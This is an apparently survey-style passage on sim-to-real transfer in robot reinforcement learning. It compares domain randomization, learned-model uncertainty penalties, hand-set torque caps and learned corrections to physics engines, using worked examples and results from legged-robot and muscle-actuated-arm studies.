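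Training over a set of simulators also brings back the selection effect. In work published from 2018 onwards, Muratore and colleagues call this simulation optimization bias. The best policy for a finite sample of simulators scores higher on that sample than any policy would over the whole range.

Suppose the simulators differ in one number ξ, whose variance is 20. The policy sets one number, θ, and earns 100 − (θ − ξ)². The best θ is the mean of ξ, which earns 80 on average. A policy trained on n randomly drawn simulators instead sets θ to the average of their ξ values, which gives the following exact expected results.

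| Simulators used in training | Average return on those simulators | Average return on new ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 |
| 2 | 90 | 70 |
| 5 | 84 | 76 |
| 20 | 81 | 79 |

The estimate is 20/n above the best achievable average of 80, and the policy falls 20/n below it. Muratore and colleagues' algorithm checks for this during training. It compares the candidate policy with others trained on fresh simulators, estimates how much performance the candidate could still be losing, and stops training when that estimate plus a margin for chance is small enough.

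In most current practice, engineers draw new simulator parameters for every run, which makes n very large and nearly eliminates the bias. The mismatch between their parameter ranges and the real robot remains, and more draws from the same ranges do not reduce it.

### What randomization costs

A policy that has to work in every simulator gives up performance in each one. According to *World Translation* (2026), randomization and parameter fitting sacrifice either the best possible policy or the ability to model effects outside a predefined structure.

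Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, measured this on a two-legged robot with point feet, weighing about 19 kg. They trained policies in Isaac Sim and tested them in MuJoCo with either a 15 kg load on the torso or a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.25. The narrow randomization ranges covered loads up to 3 kg and friction from 0.4 to 1.2, so both tests fell outside them. The wide ranges covered loads up to 20 kg and friction from 0.05 to 1.5. The table gives the share of ten-second segments that each policy completed, averaged over three training runs.

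| Training | 15 kg load | Slippery floor |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow randomization | 3% | 54% |
| Wide randomization | 0% | 0% |
| Wide randomization, with a network that infers the conditions | 70% | 95% |
| Simulator with fitted load and friction | 96% | 0% |
| Learned model adapted to the test conditions | 97% | 99% |

The policy trained with wide randomization scored zeros because Dai and colleagues required upright walking. It walked without falling, but in a deep crouch, on its knees, because a low centre of mass is safe at any load and on any floor in the range. A looser criterion would have given it a much higher score, but the crouch is still a clear example of how too wide a range affects a gait.

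Inferring the conditions from recent sensor readings recovered much of the loss. The policy can then walk differently with and without a load. Under the load, its error in following speed commands was still 0.44 m/s, compared with 0.24 m/s for the adapted model's policy, and it used about 50% more power. On the slippery floor, the two were almost equally accurate.

Fitting the parameters worked well for the load but failed for the floor. The procedure estimated the floor's friction coefficient at 0.89, more than three times the true value, and the policy trained in that simulator failed every segment. A single fitted value does not show how far off it might be. Fitting a range of plausible values and training the policy across it would at least have given the policy a chance of encountering a slippery floor.

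The comparison favours methods that use data from the test conditions. The fitted simulator and the adapted model both had about 30 minutes of this data, and the randomized policies had none.

### One quadruped trained both ways

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A quadruped earns a reward equal to its speed in metres per second. On level ground, its legs need a peak torque of 15 + 20v N·m to run at speed v, which is 55 N·m at 2 m/s. The real robot's motors weaken when they turn quickly, so it falls at any speed above 2.8 m/s. The log contains runs up to 2 m/s on dry floors and slow climbs on slopes.

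One engineer trains the policy in a model learned from this log. The networks have never seen a motor weaken, and their average prediction is that the robot can reach 4 m/s. They agree closely up to 2 m/s, and beyond that their disagreement is u = (v − 2)². The penalized reward is v − λ(v − 2)², which is highest at

v = 2 + 1/(2λ).

With λ = 1, the robot runs at 2.5 m/s, which is faster than anything in the log but still within its ability. With λ = 0.5, the policy pushes it toward 3 m/s and it falls.

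Another engineer uses a physics engine whose motors deliver 80 N·m at any speed. A policy trained with this motor model would run at 3.25 m/s and fall on the real robot. The engineer suspects that the model overstates the torque and caps it at 45 N·m, which limits the robot to 1.5 m/s.

| Situation | Learned model, λ = 1 | Engine, 45 N·m cap |
|---|---|---|
| Dry level floor | runs at 2.5 m/s | walks at 1.5 m/s |
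| Dry slope that needs 60 N·m at 1 m/s | climbs | stalls |
| Wet floor, where feet slip above 50 N·m | slips | walks at 1.5 m/s |

The penalty does not reduce performance on the slope, because the logged data includes slow climbing and the networks make similar predictions for it. The cap applies equally to the slope and the sprint, though the engine's motor model was wrong only at high speed.

On the wet floor, the cap helps by luck. The engineer chose it with the motors in mind, but lower torque also reduces the sideways force on the feet. The penalty does not help, because the log has no wet floors and the robot's state does not include friction. The networks get the same input for running at 2 m/s on water as on dry concrete, so they all predict grip and u is close to zero. They might disagree more after the first slip, but the penalty acts only during training.

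With a torque cap of 65 N·m, the robot would match the learned policy on dry ground, at 2.5 m/s on level ground and 1 m/s on the slope, and would also slip on the wet floor. To choose that cap, the engineer would need to know roughly where the motors weaken. The penalty produced the 2.5 m/s speed without anyone knowing this, but only because λ happened to be above 0.625, the value at which the chosen speed reaches 2.8 m/s.

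Too large an uncertainty penalty and too tight a torque cap cause different failures. As the penalty weight λ grows, the robot's speed falls towards 2 m/s, the fastest speed with good data, and goes no lower. Tightening the cap slows the robot at every speed, until at 15 N·m it can only stand. A large penalty can also stop the robot when the reward for moving is small compared with the uncertainty of any movement, as on ANYmal D, where a λ of 2 or more left the robot standing still.

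### Point by point

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* treats MOPO, MOReL and similar methods as heuristics for addressing one version of the simulator's reality gap.

| | Learned pessimism | Hand-set caution |
|---|---|---|
| What decides where it applies | how well the log covers a state and action | the engineer's judgement |
| Reach | each state-action pair separately | usually every state |
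| Errors it catches | gaps in the data where the networks disagree | weaknesses of the physics that someone knows about |
| Errors it misses | mistakes that all the networks share | effects that nobody thought of |
| Guarantee | a lower bound on the return, if u is never too small | none for the real robot |
| What to tune | λ or a threshold, mostly by test runs | limits, ranges and reward weights, by measurement and test runs |
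| When overdone | the policy repeats logged behaviour or stands still | the robot is slow, weak or crouched everywhere |

Randomization is a partly global and partly local form of caution. The engineer sets one friction range for all of training, but the range affects the motion only when a foot pushes hard enough to slip in some of the simulators.

Missing data also calls for a different response in a physics engine. A learned model has no reason to be right where the log is empty, whereas Newton's laws still hold there. *Improving Offline Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Simulators* (2024) builds on this by combining a log from the true environment with runs from an imperfect simulator, giving less weight to simulated transitions that conflict with the real ones. If the log lacks a state altogether, the simulated data keeps its full weight, since nothing contradicts it. An uncertainty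 penalty does the reverse and is largest where the log is empty. Giving simulated data full weight in unrecorded states is sensible if the simulator's errors are similar everywhere and risky if they are worst in those states, as with the motors in the quadruped example.

Other methods apply local pessimism to an engine. *H2O+* describes two earlier methods, DARC and DARA, that subtract a penalty from the reward based on the gap between simulated and real dynamics. *COSBO* (2024) replaces COMBO's learned model with a slightly inaccurate simulator, which is possible because COMBO's pessimism does not rely on disagreement between models.

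The guarantee for worst-case training over a set of simulators, like MOPO's, rests on an assumption that is hard to check. The lowest return over the set is a lower bound on the real return only if the real robot behaves like one of the simulators. This assumption may be nearly true for a load or a floor, but it is false for the robot as a whole if every simulator leaves out the same effect. Even when the assumption holds, EPOpt's average over the worst 10% isn't a strict lower bound. A torque cap comes with no theorem about return, but unlike a penalty, engineers can build it into the real motors' software, where it holds in every state, including those no one foresaw.

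Hand-set values are also easier to check one at a time. An engineer can weigh the robot, test a motor on a bench and drag a foot across the floor to measure friction, but no comparable test exists for the penalty weight λ.

In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) tested how reliably the disagreement in Li and colleagues' released ANYmal D model indicates prediction error. The disagreement ranked errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over 100-step rollouts, but greatly understated their size. Only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one standard deviation of the prediction, against 68% for a calibrated estimate. If the errors were normally distributed, the spread would have been about 17 times too small. A large enough penalty weight λ can make up for a constant factor, and λ = 1.0 did produce working policies, but that value doesn't measure the actual size of the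 errors.

Singh also found that each head predicts such a low variance because the released code trains the heads with a loss that is smallest when the variance is zero. The low variances in Li and colleagues' test are therefore not evidence that the robot's motion has little randomness.

More accurate prediction didn't reliably give better policies in Singh's tests. Singh built a MuJoCo model of ANYmal D and fine-tuned 18 copies of the released learned model on data from that simulation. All 18 predicted the new physics better than the released model did, both one and eight steps ahead, yet policies trained in 13 of them failed. It was more useful to take a policy already known to walk and run it in each learned model. This ranked the models well, though it was only a secondary test. All the data came from simulations of one gait on flat ground, so the tests don't show what would happen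 on hardware.

### Correcting an engine with real data

Recent work combines the two approaches by keeping the engine and learning only what it gets wrong. *Neural Fidelity Calibration for Informative Sim-to-Real Adaptation* (2026) writes the real next state as

s′ = f(s,a) + g(s,a) + noise,

where f is the engine with its fitted parameters and g is a learned correction. Fitting the parameters alone fails if the engine leaves out a real effect, because no value of mass or friction can stand in for it.

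A learned correction can be applied at different points in a simulation. *ASAP* (2025), a method for agile humanoid movement, replays recorded actions from the real robot in the simulator and compares the resulting motions. One version predicts the difference between the real and simulated next states. Another changes the action so that the simulator ends up where the real robot did. *Contact-UAN* (2026) also corrects the simulator's input. It adjusts the joint positions that the policy commands and leaves the engine's rigid-body equations, contact solver and integration unchanged. The engine still computes the motion, so even a bad correction can't put a foot through the floor unless the engine itself would allow it. *Towards Bridging the Gap between Large-Scale Pretraining and Efficient Finetuning* (2026) combines known rigid-body equations with a learned residual for humanoids.

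When a learned model corrects a physics engine, engineers can train an ensemble of corrections and penalize the policy where they disagree. The penalty then applies only to the part of the simulation learned from data.

Schneider, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Muscle-Actuated Robots via Generalized Actuator Networks*, built such a system for a robot arm with four joints, moved by pneumatic artificial muscles. The arm's links obey simple equations. The muscles and tendons don't, because their response depends on friction, temperature and recent movement. Schneider and colleagues therefore let MuJoCo simulate the links and objects, and trained networks to predict the muscles' effect:

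1. Move the real arm at random for about 1.4 hours, in 2,500 motions of two seconds, and record the joint positions and commands.
2. Train a network to output a torque for each joint, so that the engine, given these torques, arrives at the recorded next position. This requires no torque sensors.
3. Train five such networks, and pick one at random at each step of the simulation.
4. Add up the standard deviations of the five networks' torques over the four joints, and subtract a multiple of the sum from the reward.
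5. Train the policy with PPO in this simulator and run it on the real arm with no further training.

The policies reached target positions, swung a ball on a string into a cup, and returned table-tennis balls. An analytic muscle model with 37 parameters fitted to the same data was much less accurate than the networks.

Removing the disagreement penalty worsened table tennis performance in 100 real trials, but results on the other two tasks were mixed. Schneider and colleagues think their data covered the arm's movements well enough to leave little uncertainty. On the reaching task, they could cut the data to 33 minutes without losing performance. With less data, policies trained with a single network got worse faster than those trained with the ensemble.

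Schneider and colleagues also penalize rapid changes in the command, using a term that engineers commonly set by hand. Its effect was clearer, as success fell on all three tasks when they reduced this penalty to a fifth. The recorded motions were smooth, so a jerky policy leaves the region where the networks are accurate. In this system, the penalty keeps the policy near its data as well as saving energy and wear.

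The disagreement penalty covers only the muscles. If the engine computes the ball's bounce wrongly, all five networks still agree, because none of them predicts the bounce. The arm also changes as its tendons stretch and its parts wear, so the networks need new data regularly.

Dai and colleagues keep less of the physics engine. They use it to generate varied training data for a fully learned model, then fine-tune part of that model on real data. They train the policy inside this model, with a penalty subtracted from the reward for disagreement among several output heads. In simulation, they tested three penalty weights, with 500 runs per setting.

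| Penalty weight | Success with 15 kg load | Success on slippery floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.4% | 77.6% |
| 1 | 97.0% | 93.6% |
| 10 | 83.4% | 60.4% |

The penalty made little difference under the load but a large difference on the slippery floor. Setting its weight to ten times the best value was worse than using no penalty. Rollout length mattered even more. On the slippery floor, success fell from 93.6% with 100-step rollouts to 12.6% with 1,000-step rollouts, so the penalty alone did not make long rollouts safe.

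The variety of the data also mattered. A model trained on data from a single finished policy predicted steady walking for another policy that collapsed immediately in the simulator. Dai and colleagues varied the number of policies that supplied the data while keeping the total at 40,000 transitions. The fine-tuned policy scored 0.15 with data from one policy, 0.42 with 50 and 0.90 with 320. For the real robot, they used 20 policies to collect about 30 minutes of data for each condition. The original policy failed all five trials with the load and all five on an oiled surface. The adapted policies succeeded in four of five trials with the load and all five on the oiled surface. The improvement is large, but five trials are too few to estimate the success rates precisely.

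A method can also respond to uncertainty about a correction with optimism. *Neural Fidelity Calibration* (Yu and Liu, 2026) estimates a probability distribution over the simulator's parameters and its remaining errors while the robot is working, then leans towards the favourable possibilities. On a wheeled robot with a broken axle, driving through snow, mud and wet grass, the method raised the success rate on rough terrain from 26% to 70%. The abstract reports this gain for the whole method, so it doesn't show that optimism was better than caution would have been. Optimism is easier to justify for this robot than for Schneider and colleagues' arm or Dai and colleagues' walker, whose policies stop learning before deployment. The wheeled robot monitors its own motion for anomalies and fine-tunes its policy when it detects one, so it can correct a mistaken guess on the next attempt if it survives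 the first.
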